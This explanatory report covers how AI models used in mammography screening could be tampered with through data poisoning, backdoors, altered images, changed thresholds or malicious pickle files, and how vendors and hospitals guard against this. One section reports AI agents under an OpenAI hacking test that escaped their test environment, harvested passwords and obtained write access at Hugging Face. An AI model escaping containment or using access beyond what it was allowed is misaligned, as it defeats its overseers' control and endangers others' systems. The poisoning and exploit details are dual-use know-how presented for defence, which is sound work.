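# Tampered AI models in mammography screening: how they could arise, what harm they could do, and how hospitals and vendors guard against them

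## How is AI used in breast cancer screening?

In breast cancer screening, women who have no symptoms have regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, to find tumours early, when treatment works best. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports about 2.3 million new cases of the disease and 0.7 million deaths among women each year. Randomised trials have confirmed that screening with mammograms reduces deaths. Specialists read the images by eye, and in a growing number of programmes an artificial intelligence (AI) model now scores them as well. The model is software that has learned from large collections of earlier mammograms which patterns tend to go with cancer.

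A tampered model is one whose behaviour someone has deliberately changed through its training data, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output) or the software around it. Evidence about the danger comes from laboratory experiments, failures that occurred without tampering, and hypothetical scenarios, which are not equally strong evidence. How much harm a tampered model could do depends primarily on how a screening programme uses it. A wrong score matters much more when no radiologist reads the image than when two radiologists read every image regardless of the score.

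### One screening visit

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, and about 70% accept. Sweden invites women from 40 to 74, most of them every 18 to 24 months. At the visit, a radiographer presses each breast flat and takes two X-rays of it from different angles, making four images in a standard examination. The woman then goes home without a result.

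The mammograms are read later. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram and there is a procedure for settling disagreements. In the UK, a third expert or a panel makes the final decision, which is called arbitration. German radiologists may hold a consensus conference. Most women receive a letter with a normal result and hear nothing more until the next invitation. The programme recalls a small number for further tests, usually more X-ray views and an ultrasound scan. If an area still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue that a laboratory examines for cancer cells.

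An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts interval cancers at around 30% of all cancers in screened women. The reader may have missed the tumour, but it may also have been impossible to make out on the mammogram or have grown quickly after the visit. Nobody can tell on the day of the reading which women with a normal result will be diagnosed before their next screen, so the count of interval cancers for a given year is complete only two or three years later.

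The table below gives the usual measures for 1,000 women under ordinary double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports the underlying rates, which come from the comparison group of MASAI, a large Swedish trial. The rates are averages over about 53,000 women, so the table includes decimals.

| Measure | What it counts | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
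| Recall rate | Women called back for further tests | About 20 |
| Sensitivity | Share of all cancers that screening finds | 5.0 of 6.8 (74%) |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who get a normal result | About 978 of 993 (98.5%) |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that appear between two screens | 1.8 |

About 15 of the 20 recalled women turn out not to have cancer and are counted as false positives. Programmes are short of readers because two specialists each read 1,000 examinations to find five cancers. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, more than a fifth of the UK's breast radiology workforce will retire by 2030.

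### What the model returns

AI products generally give each examination a score and mark suspicious areas on the images. Transpara, the Dutch product used in the MASAI trial, scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marks suspicious masses and calcifications (small calcium deposits that sometimes accompany a tumour). *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, shows a typical case in which the software has outlined an invasive tumour on a 71-year-old woman's mammograms and given it a level of suspicion.

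A score does nothing by itself. The programme has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the AI's output counts as suspicious, and attach an action to it, such as a second reading or a discussion between radiologists. Choosing the threshold is a trade between missed cancers and needless work, and Norwegian data show the terms. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared the scores of 13,896 past examinations with what had happened to the women, 1,254 of whom had cancer. If only a score of 10 counts as suspicious, the software flags 80% of the cancers and about 9% of the normal examinations. Counting a 9 as suspicious too would raise the share of cancers to about 87%, by arithmetic on the same counts, and double the share of normal examinations to 18%. (The sample held far more cancers than a real screening population does, so these shares are informative and the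 raw totals are not.)

Even with a strict threshold, some women with cancer score below it. In the Norwegian sample, 26 women with cancer had a score of 1, the lowest possible, and in 23 of them the disease was found only as an interval cancer. Nobody had tampered with that model. It is therefore normal for some women who later prove to have cancer to receive low scores, and a single case is not a sign of tampering.

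Thresholds are also specific to a model's version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one. An update can therefore change who gets a second reading even if the hospital changes no settings.

### Four uses of AI in reading

In its most limited role, AI assists radiologists, who read as before but with its score and marks on the screen beside the images. In one experiment that *ESR Essentials* cites, this raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, without increasing reading time. The software can also serve as an extra reader in addition to the radiologists, which can add recalls but cannot remove a human reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD,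 a Swedish study in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's output. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had judged it normal.

In triage, the software scores each examination first, and those with low scores get one human reader instead of two. Tampering is more serious in this role because a falsely low score removes the second reader and also gives the remaining reader reason to think there is probably nothing to find.

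In the third use, the AI replaces one of the two readers for every examination, and humans arbitrate when it disagrees with the remaining radiologist. If the software wrongly marks an examination as normal, the cancer can be found at that visit only if the radiologist notices it and the case goes to arbitration.

In the last use, AI reads at least some of the examinations without a human, and a low score is the final result. The evidence for this use comes largely from recalculating the results of studies in which humans did read the mammograms. For example, researchers used the ScreenTrustCAD data to calculate how many cancers each combination of readers would have caught among 269 women with screen-detected cancer. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* gives the totals as 250 for two radiologists, 261 for one radiologist plus AI, and 246 for AI alone. AI alone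 would also have cut recalls by 47%. These results are encouraging for a model that works as intended, but radiologists read all of the mammograms, so no woman received a result from AI alone.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. The investigators applied a model to 30,724 past examinations and proposed that radiologists read only the high-risk ones. This would reduce human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. Removing one of two readers from every examination would save only half the work, so a 70% saving means that many examinations would have no human reader.

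As of late 2026, the first two uses have entered routine care in parts of Europe. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions and other parts of Europe have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. She says there is "a rather low bar to get started" because, in principle, a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied everyday use of AI in Germany's screening programme, which requires two independent radiologists for each examination.

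The UK is still testing AI in breast screening. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes the EDITH trial, which plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three pathways: ordinary double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI as triage. In the triage pathway, images with a very high AI score go to arbitration whatever the readers think. Women whose mammograms the software cannot process, such as some with breast implants, get two human readers. An AI pathway succeeds on detection if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and on recall if it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000. Recruitment has started in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. At least one human expert will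 look at every image in all three pathways, so EDITH will not settle whether software can safely read alone, a use that is still being researched.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on any of these uses comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Skåne, southern Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. After 19 exclusions, they analysed 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group. Women could opt out. Participants did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

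In the AI group, Transpara first scored every examination. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which the team expected to be about a tenth of the total. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), readers were also to recall the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms. All readers in this group could see the scores and marks, so the trial combined triage with reading aid, and their separate effects cannot be determined from it. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

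The results came out in three stages. An early safety analysis of 80,033 women found no loss of detection, with 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other. Recall rates were 2.2% and 2.0%. Sánchez reports that the detection figures in the full population were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a relative increase of 29% that is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. This reduction follows almost directly from the reading rule. If nine examinations in ten get one reading and the tenth gets two, the average is 1.1 readings, compared with 2 in standard practice.

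The trial's last stage covered interval cancers, its main outcome. Higher detection would mean little if the many single readings had missed other cancers. The team had set the passing limit in advance: the interval cancer rate with AI could be no more than 20% above the standard rate. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, a summary of the paper in *The Lancet*, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (82 and 93 women). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just under the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its target.

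The trial did not establish that AI lowers the number of interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents a 12% reduction as a finding, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly calls the difference non-significant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these are descriptive counts and need the same caution. The evidence for higher sensitivity with AI is stronger (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

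Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening round, so AI allowed earlier treatment. Others might never have caused illness, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. The European position paper interprets the extra cancers as early detection because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. These features are consistent with early detection, but they cannot show which of the women would otherwise have fallen ill. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

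The trial also did not study deliberate interference. Its registered outcomes cover cancers, recalls, workload and cost, not corrupted models, altered images or faulty updates. MASAI's results therefore apply to one product, Transpara version 1.7, working as intended in one Swedish region. The trial did not measure how many cancers the single reader would have caught if the scores had been systematically wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, could lower that number further.

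### Changed models and changed images

Interference can take three main forms. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model produce a chosen output when a particular feature, the trigger, is present, and behave normally otherwise. An adversarial image is one altered to mislead a model that has not itself been changed.

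Poisoning and backdoors both leave the hospital with a tampered model, and poisoned data is one way to plant a backdoor. An adversarial image leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the vendor's original model gives a mammogram with a small tumour a score of 10, but the hospital's system reports a 3. If someone altered the image on its way from the X-ray machine to the software, running the untouched original through the hospital's model will bring back the 10. If someone altered the model instead, the 3 will return each time until the hospital runs the same image through a clean copy of the software. An altered image affects only the woman it belongs to, while an altered model goes on to score other women's mammograms at every hospital that installed the same copy.

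## Who makes and updates a mammography model, and where could it be altered?

A mammography model passes through several organisations before it reaches a hospital, and the number of women an alteration would affect depends on where in this chain it happens. A changed setting at one clinic affects only that clinic's patients, whereas a change at the vendor reaches every customer. AuntMinnie's *Lunit gets FDA nod for next-gen 3D mammography AI algorithm* (2026) reports that Lunit, a South Korean vendor, claims more than 330 screening sites across the Americas, which together account for about one million screening mammograms a year. If all the sites ran the same product and version, an alteration at the vendor could affect all of those mammograms, compared with roughly 3,000 a year for an alteration at an average site.

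### From the image archive to the reading room

Hospitals and screening programmes hold the mammograms a model learns from. The labels (the recorded answers, such as "cancer" or "normal") come from pathology laboratories, radiologists and later visits. In November 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a summary of how ScreenPoint Medical built its product, Transpara. ScreenPoint trained the algorithms on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, then tested them on 10,207 separate examinations from seven European Union countries and the US. Most of the normal examinations had at least a year of normal follow-up.

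Some archives serve many research groups, including OPTIMAM, a database of mammograms from NHS screening. *An optimization framework to guide the choice of thresholds* describes how researchers used OPTIMAM images to evaluate Mirai, a model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. If someone altered the images or labels in a shared archive, every group that later copied them would receive the altered data.

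Labels can depend on very few people. For a 2026 test of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which reads ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, two or three radiologists reviewed each of 2,412 examinations, and the most experienced one made the final decision. The radiologists could consult biopsy reports, according to the FDA's published summary. Anyone able to edit the final decisions could change the labels that Lunit tested its software against. Therapixel, the French maker of MammoScreen, limits this kind of damage by using each data source for either training or testing, so a single corrupted source could affect the model or its test, but not both.

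Developers often start with pretrained weights, which come from earlier training on other images, and adapt them to mammograms. They write the training program with open-source libraries, which are collections of free code that many companies use, such as PyTorch for building neural networks and MONAI for working with medical images. The vendor trains and tests the model, packages it with other software and releases it. Some hospitals get the package from the vendor, and others get it through a platform that carries several companies' products.

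In the hospital, the model is one of several components. Transpara runs on its own processing unit, which receives mammograms in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends results to radiologists' workstations or the image archive. Staff configure it through a service interface, and other companies supply the screen display. If someone altered the software between the model and the radiologist, the radiologist could see a wrong score even when the model had calculated the right one.

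Switching between approved settings can change a model's results considerably. Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.2, which reads tomosynthesis images, lets users choose among three decision thresholds. The FDA's 2026 summary reports Lunit's test of the software on 3,277 examinations. At the default threshold of 0.1, the software flagged 91.1% of cancers and correctly passed 77.6% of examinations without cancer. At 0.6, the figures were 81.5% and 93.4%. In a hypothetical case of misuse, someone with access to the settings could raise the threshold from 0.1 to 0.6, making the software miss almost ten more cancers in every hundred without changing its weights.

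The table lists what an attacker could in principle do at each link in the chain, given how that link works. It is not a record of attacks that have happened.

| Link | Who controls it | Access an attacker would need | Reach of one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image archives and labels | Hospitals, screening programmes, archive managers | Permission to add or edit images or diagnoses | Every model trained on a later copy |
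| Public datasets | The research group that published them and the hosting site | The publisher's account or control of the site | Every developer who downloads the altered version |
| Pretrained weights | The original developer and the hosting site | The developer's account or permission to replace files | Every product built from the altered file, possibly at several vendors |
| Open-source libraries | Volunteer and company maintainers | A maintainer's account, or harmful code that maintainers accept | Every product that includes the altered release |
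| Vendor training | The vendor | A staff account or a break-in on the training computers | All hospitals that install the resulting version |
| Release | The vendor | Control of the system that packages the software | All hospitals that install that package |
| Delivery platform | The vendor or a separate platform company | Administrator rights on the platform | The platform's customers for that product, from one hospital to hundreds |
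| Hospital configuration | Hospital IT staff, radiologists, service engineers | A login to the settings | One hospital, or a group that shares an installation |
| Later updates | The vendor, and hospitals that can decline them | The same access as for training or release | All hospitals that accept the update |

An attacker at the start of the chain could reach several vendors but would have little control over the outcome. Each vendor chooses its data, trains the model further and tests it, and any of these steps may weaken the attacker's change. An attacker at a hospital would have direct control but would affect few patients. An attacker in a vendor's training and release systems would have both direct control and wide reach, so those systems should have the strongest protection.

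### How commercial products change

As far as the FDA records show, the vendor of a commercial mammography product trains a model, freezes its weights and releases it as a numbered version, which hospitals use until they install the next. A model could instead be built to keep learning from the mammograms it scores. Each hospital's copy would then drift away from the others, and anyone who could influence the local images or diagnoses could gradually influence the model.

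Most of these products reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the vendor shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The vendor may also ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets it make specified changes later without a new submission. FDA's public database, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), shows whether each clearance included an authorised plan.

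| Product | Clearance | Main change | PCCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara 2.1.0 | FDA, November 2024 | New algorithms, comparison with earlier mammograms | None mentioned in the letter |
| MammoScreen 4 | FDA, July 2025 | Images from another Hologic machine | Yes |
| Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.2 | FDA, March 2026 | Images from two more manufacturers, extra thresholds | No |
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.10 | FDA, April 2026 | Updated AI model | None mentioned in the letter |
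| MammoScreen 5 | FDA, June 2026 | Not given in the database entry | No |
| Transpara 2.1.0 | FDA, August 2026 | Not given in the database entry | No |

The "No" for Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.2 comes from *K253796 Lunit INSIGHT DBT (V1.2)* (2026) on 510k Database, a website that republishes FDA data. The FDA also cleared the previous version, 1.1, without a plan in October 2024. It did the same for Saige-Dx 3.1.0, from the US company DeepHealth, in December 2024 and for MammoSightAI, which sorts examinations by urgency, in May 2026. Among these records, only MammoScreen 4 and MammoScreen BD, both from Therapixel, have a plan. The FDA authorised the one for MammoScreen BD in August 2025. These records cover only a selection of products, so they do not show what share of the whole market has a plan.

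Lunit's INSIGHT MMG is an example of how a model changes without a plan. Lunit replaced the product's AI model and removed one way of displaying the results. Although the intended use stayed the same, the company made a new submission and tested the software again.

The clearance for MammoScreen 4, which the software consultancy Innolitics hosts in full, describes two future changes that the plan permits. Therapixel may extend the product to images from GE machines without retraining it, and to images from another manufacturer with retraining. Before releasing either change, the company must show that the software performs about as well on the new images as on those from Hologic machines. It measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. When the compared images come from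 different women, the 95% confidence interval must in most configurations rule out a drop in AUC of more than 0.02.

Therapixel then emails its customers at least two weeks before it installs the update, and they can opt out during that time. A hospital that does not respond will presumably get the new version. This is still a fixed release, because the vendor retrains and tests the model before any hospital receives it. But an altered update could reach a hospital simply because the hospital did not opt out.

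ScreenPoint obtained the second Transpara clearance in the table through a "Special" 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a vendor's own cleared product. Both entries list version 2.1.0, and the later one does not describe the change. The weights may be identical, since the change could concern compatible machines or some other part of the software. A hospital would have to compare the files or ask ScreenPoint to know whether two copies of "Transpara 2.1.0" contain the same model.

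The FDA records also leave out many smaller changes. A vendor needs a new submission only for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. It must review, approve and document other changes itself, so the vendor's files contain the product's complete history. For clearance, the FDA assesses the product that the vendor describes and tests, not the copy that a hospital receives. The FDA also warns in its clearance letters that clearance does not mean the device meets every other legal requirement.

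Fixed versions make some tampering easier to investigate because all hospitals with the same release should have the same weights, so a copy that differs from the rest is suspicious. But if the alteration happened before release, every copy will match and comparing them won't reveal it. Such a version could stay in use for a long time. About 17 months passed between the clearances of Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.1 and 1.2, and almost 12 between those of MammoScreen 4 and 5.

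### Mirai, an openly available model in clinical use

Mirai has no such chain of vendor releases. *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening* describes it as open source and freely available for research. A hospital that downloads it takes over much of the vendor's work, because its own team has to get the right files, connect them to the X-ray system, choose a threshold and decide whether to accept later changes.

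One hospital has done this with real patients. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,145 screening mammograms at an urban US hospital where 92% of patients have publicly funded insurance or none. Between December 2024 and June 2025, Mirai calculated each woman's one-year cancer risk immediately after her mammogram. The team wanted to offer the tenth of women at highest risk an immediate reading and further tests the same day.

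The researchers ran Mirai on 114,229 of the hospital's own mammograms, taken from 2006 to 2023, to find the score that marked off the top tenth. In live use, this threshold flagged 525 women, or 12.7%. One or two days a week, staff offered the faster service to the flagged women, and 100 accepted. Their median wait for a screening result was 13 minutes, compared with 192 minutes for flagged women on other days. Mirai had flagged 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found in the whole group.

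The study did not involve tampering, but its design determines what a tampered copy of Mirai could have done. Radiologists read every mammogram and never saw Mirai's scores, although on days with the faster service they knew which women it had prioritised. A woman given a falsely low score would have lost her place in the fast queue, but a radiologist would still have read her mammogram. The delay could have been substantial. Among women with screen-detected cancers, the median time from mammogram to biopsy was 5.6 days in the fast group and 73.6 days among flagged women on other days. These medians are rough because they come from only six and ten women, respectively. Falsely high scores would have filled the queue with women who did not need it.

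The threshold needs as much protection as the model, and it can also go wrong by accident. Chung and colleagues mention a study by Friedewald and colleagues, who set the threshold of a different triage system to flag 14% of patients. In practice, it flagged 29%, a calibration failure with no sign of an attacker. A hospital that suddenly sees twice as many flagged women should therefore investigate the settings and the mix of patients as well as possible tampering.

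Mirai's openness helps defenders because independent researchers can examine its code and run the same images through several copies, which they generally cannot do with a commercial product. But anyone can also alter a copy and pass it on under the same name. The team in this study was unusually well placed to know what it was running, because one of its members, Adam Yala, was lead author on the papers that introduced and validated Mirai. Another hospital would have to check for itself that its download was the original.

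### Why opening a model file can run code

Many research models come in pickle, a file format of the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a program's objects in the computer's memory. Python follows these instructions when someone opens the file, and they can include calls to other functions on the computer. An attacker who can alter the file can therefore add an instruction that runs their own program. A file containing only the model's weights could not do this, because weights are just numbers.

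The harmful code runs when the file is opened, before the model scores any mammograms. It has the same permissions as the person or service that opened the file. On a vendor's training computer, it might change other models or the training data. In a hospital, it might reach patients' images or the software that passes on the scores. Tests of the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because the weights in the file may be good.

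Safer formats store only the model's numbers and the names of its parts. Recent versions of PyTorch also block most of the instructions a pickle file can contain by default. These measures reduce the danger as long as developers use them and the loading software has no flaws. A mistake in the file-opening code of a shared library such as MONAI could expose every product that used that code on untrusted files.

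Hospitals may struggle to find out whether such a flaw affects them. Lunit's public summary for INSIGHT MMG, for example, lists the standards the company followed to develop the software but none of the libraries in it. A hospital that reads about a flaw in a library would have to ask the vendor, unless it already has a list of the software's components.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

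Hugging Face runs one of the main websites for sharing models and datasets, so developers may rely on it for both. In July 2026 intruders got into its internal systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces the attack to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of steps on their own. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped from the test environment. OpenAI believes they were looking for solutions to the test, and there is no indication that they targeted medical models.

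The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on a server, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From there they collected passwords and access keys and moved into other internal systems. The danger of hidden code therefore extends beyond model files to anything that a computer processes automatically.

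On 16 July, while still investigating, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets. It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it had checked and found clean. It released a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the later report established that the agents had obtained write permissions, which let them change some files. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code and no altered software package that had reached users. The account does not specify whether the permissions covered hosted models.

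These findings are reassuring, but they come from the company that suffered the breach. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeats the company's statement without independently checking it. A vendor that depends on a hosted model could compare it with its own copy, if it had kept one from before 9 July, the date of the attack's first recorded action. If the two files are identical, the hosted model has not changed since the copy was made.

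### Known cases of tampering

The FDA records, the Mirai study and the accounts of the Hugging Face breach contain no case of a deliberately altered clinical imaging model. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because nobody was looking for one. The FDA entries describe products that passed review, Chung and colleagues studied waiting times in the Mirai study, and Hugging Face examined its own systems.

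A proper search for altered models would have to cover reports of device failures to the FDA and its counterparts abroad, product recalls, security advisories for imaging libraries, and court cases. It would also have to separate altered models from thefts of patient data and ransomware attacks on hospitals. Even then, it could find only cases that someone had recognised. If a tampered model missed a few more cancers than usual, doctors might well assume these were ordinary misses.

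## How can bad training data corrupt a model or its update?

Someone who can alter a model's training data can corrupt the model without having access to it, because training uses that data to set the model's weights. A false diagnosis can sit in a hospital archive for years before a vendor unknowingly trains a product on it. The damage depends mainly on how many unaltered examples contradict the altered ones, and on whether the vendor trains a new model or updates an existing one.

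### Training as reducing an average error

During training, a program gives the model an image, compares the model's score with the label and calculates an error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller, and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually several times. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of backdoors, write the aim as finding the weights with the smallest total error. Dividing the total by the number of images gives the average error:

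E(w) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁; w), y₁) + L(f(x₂; w), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of training images, x is an image, y is its label and w stands for all the weights. The model's score for an image is f(x; w), and L measures how far that score is from the label. Nothing in the formula separates a true label from a false one. If someone adds m altered examples, the average splits into two parts:

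E(w) = (1 − p) × (average error on honest examples) + p × (average error on altered examples)

If someone adds m altered examples to n clean ones, the altered share is p = m/(n + m). Suppose 1,000 training images show a certain kind of mass and 800 of them are labelled "cancer". If the model cannot tell these images apart, the score that minimizes the usual error measure for yes-or-no questions is the share labelled "cancer", here 0.80. Adding 250 similar images labelled "normal" lowers that score to 800/1,250, or 0.64. With a decision threshold of 0.7, the software would stop flagging such masses. If there had been 100,000 original images with the same proportion of labels, the 250 additions would have lowered the score only to about 0.798.

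Unaltered examples therefore dilute altered ones when both show the same thing, but not when the altered images share a feature that no unaltered image has. If all 250 altered images are labelled "normal", the best score for an image with that feature is 0, whether the rest of the dataset holds ten thousand images or a million. This is how a backdoor forms, and the feature is its trigger. Real training may stop before the model has fully learned this rule, so the calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

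### Cues that mammography models learned by accident

Mammography models also learn rules that nobody intended. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a cancer model on 120,112 US examinations and 16,693 British ones from the OPTIMAM archive. The study involved no attacker. It examined whether the model relied on features that correlated with cancer in the data but had nothing to do with the disease.

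One such feature was the view marker, the lettering that shows which breast was imaged and from what angle. The researchers removed all the breast tissue from the images and trained a model on the markers alone. On US images it reached an AUC of 0.691, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. US images without a marker were about twice as likely as those with one to come from an examination with cancer (2.6% against 1.2%), and the model had learned to use this difference. On British images, where the difference was small, its AUC was only 0.542.

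The source of the images was a stronger cue. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British screening examinations in the test set, because the archive had collected extra cancers, but in only 0.9% of the US ones. The main model reached an AUC of 0.838 on the US set and 0.892 on the British set, but 0.945 on the two combined. AUC measures how often a model scores an examination with cancer above a normal one. In the combined set, about 77% of the pairs being compared match a British cancer with a normal US examination, and a model can rank many of these correctly by recognising where the images came from.

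Tsue and colleagues then drew cancers and normal examinations equally from both sources during training. The combined AUC fell to 0.920, but the AUC for each source alone rose, to 0.861 and 0.918, so the model had become better at finding cancer. They also removed diagnostic examinations, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem and which contain far more cancers. This raised the US screening AUC again, to 0.882. A bias toward images from one model of X-ray machine remained after these corrections.

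These failures arose without tampering. They show on real mammograms that a model will learn to use any feature that lowers its average error in training, including lettering outside the breast. A model's use of an odd cue is also poor evidence of tampering, because the ordinary collection and handling of data can produce it.

### General errors, errors in one group, and backdoors

Random false labels tend to make a model worse for everyone. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, with 8,000 training images in each set. When they gave 20% of the digits wrong labels, the accuracy of one simple model fell from about 90% to 83%. Another model, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. The same bad labels can therefore damage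 some models much more than others, though the experiment did not include the large neural networks that read mammograms. A vendor would notice a seven-point loss in accuracy during ordinary testing.

An error aimed at one group of women is harder to notice. Suppose a group accounts for 10% of all cancers and false labels halve the model's sensitivity for that group, from 80% to 40%. Overall sensitivity would fall only from 80% to 76%. A tester could find the problem by calculating sensitivity for each group, but would need enough cancers in each. The US test set of Tsue and colleagues contained 102 cancers among 11,593 screening examinations, so a group with a tenth of the cancers would have had about ten.

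The attacker would not need to alter the women's mammograms later, because membership of the group would itself trigger the error. The model would have to recognise the group from the image, which is plausible for some groups. Tsue and colleagues cite work by Gichoya and colleagues in which models identified patients' race from chest X-rays, although human experts could not. Unlike a backdoor, however, this attack could be diluted by unaltered examples from the same group, which would contradict the altered ones. Its effect would depend on the share of altered examples within the group, which can be much higher than the share in the whole dataset.

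A backdoor leaves ordinary images alone, so researchers measure it with two numbers:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that get the output the attacker chose. Researchers leave out images for which that output would have been correct anyway.

In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored model's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on clean data. Attacks meant to make the model misread one chosen digit as another succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with US traffic signs, the backdoored models' average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data, but they misread more than 90% of marked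 stop signs as speed-limit signs. Khan and Abusaqer got a similar result with simpler models. Their attacks succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point in 16 of 18 tests.

The two numbers can differ so much because they come from different images. If a vendor tests a mammography model on 10,000 examinations and none of them has the trigger, the model could get a perfect result and still fail on every image with the trigger. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are better measures than accuracy for screening, where a program that called every woman healthy would be right more than 99% of the time, but they also describe performance only on the images in the test set.

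A model can have a backdoor even if all its training labels are correct. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) distinguishes corrupted-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images and also sets their labels, from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images but the legitimate developer labels them. Comparing every diagnosis with the pathology report would expose many false labels but would miss an altered image with a true diagnosis.

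### What changes in an incremental update

An incremental update starts from the weights of a model the vendor has already accepted and reduces the same average error over a smaller dataset. A vendor might do this to adapt its product to a new X-ray machine or to recent patients. The retraining allowed under the MammoScreen 4 plan could be an incremental update, although retraining can also mean training from scratch.

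The smaller dataset gives each altered image more weight. 250 altered images make up 0.025% of a dataset of one million, but 2.5% of an update of 10,000. If the computer processes 32 images at a time, one pass through the million takes 31,250 steps, and about one step in 125 includes an altered image. One pass through the update takes about 313 steps, and more than half of them include at least one. The model trains on each altered image once per pass in both cases, but in the update it trains on far fewer unaltered images in between.

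Developers often train an update for a shorter time and with smaller changes to the weights, which helps the vendor by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. An attacker would also have to supply one image in every 40, which is easier to notice from a single source than one in 4,000.

These figures are harder to interpret because cancer is rare. At four images per examination, 10,000 images come from about 2,500 women, of whom about 17 would have cancer at the rates seen in the MASAI trial. The 250 altered images would far outnumber the genuine images of tumours if they were all labelled "cancer", but would make up only about 2.5% of their class if labelled "normal". Vendors usually add extra cancer cases to their training data, which changes the balance, but a small share of the whole update can still be a large share of the smaller class. *RPP* (2026), a study of backdoor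 detection, reports a preliminary finding that altering 0.3% of the data could give an attack success rate above 95% when the classes were extremely unequal in size. This result would need to be tested on mammograms.

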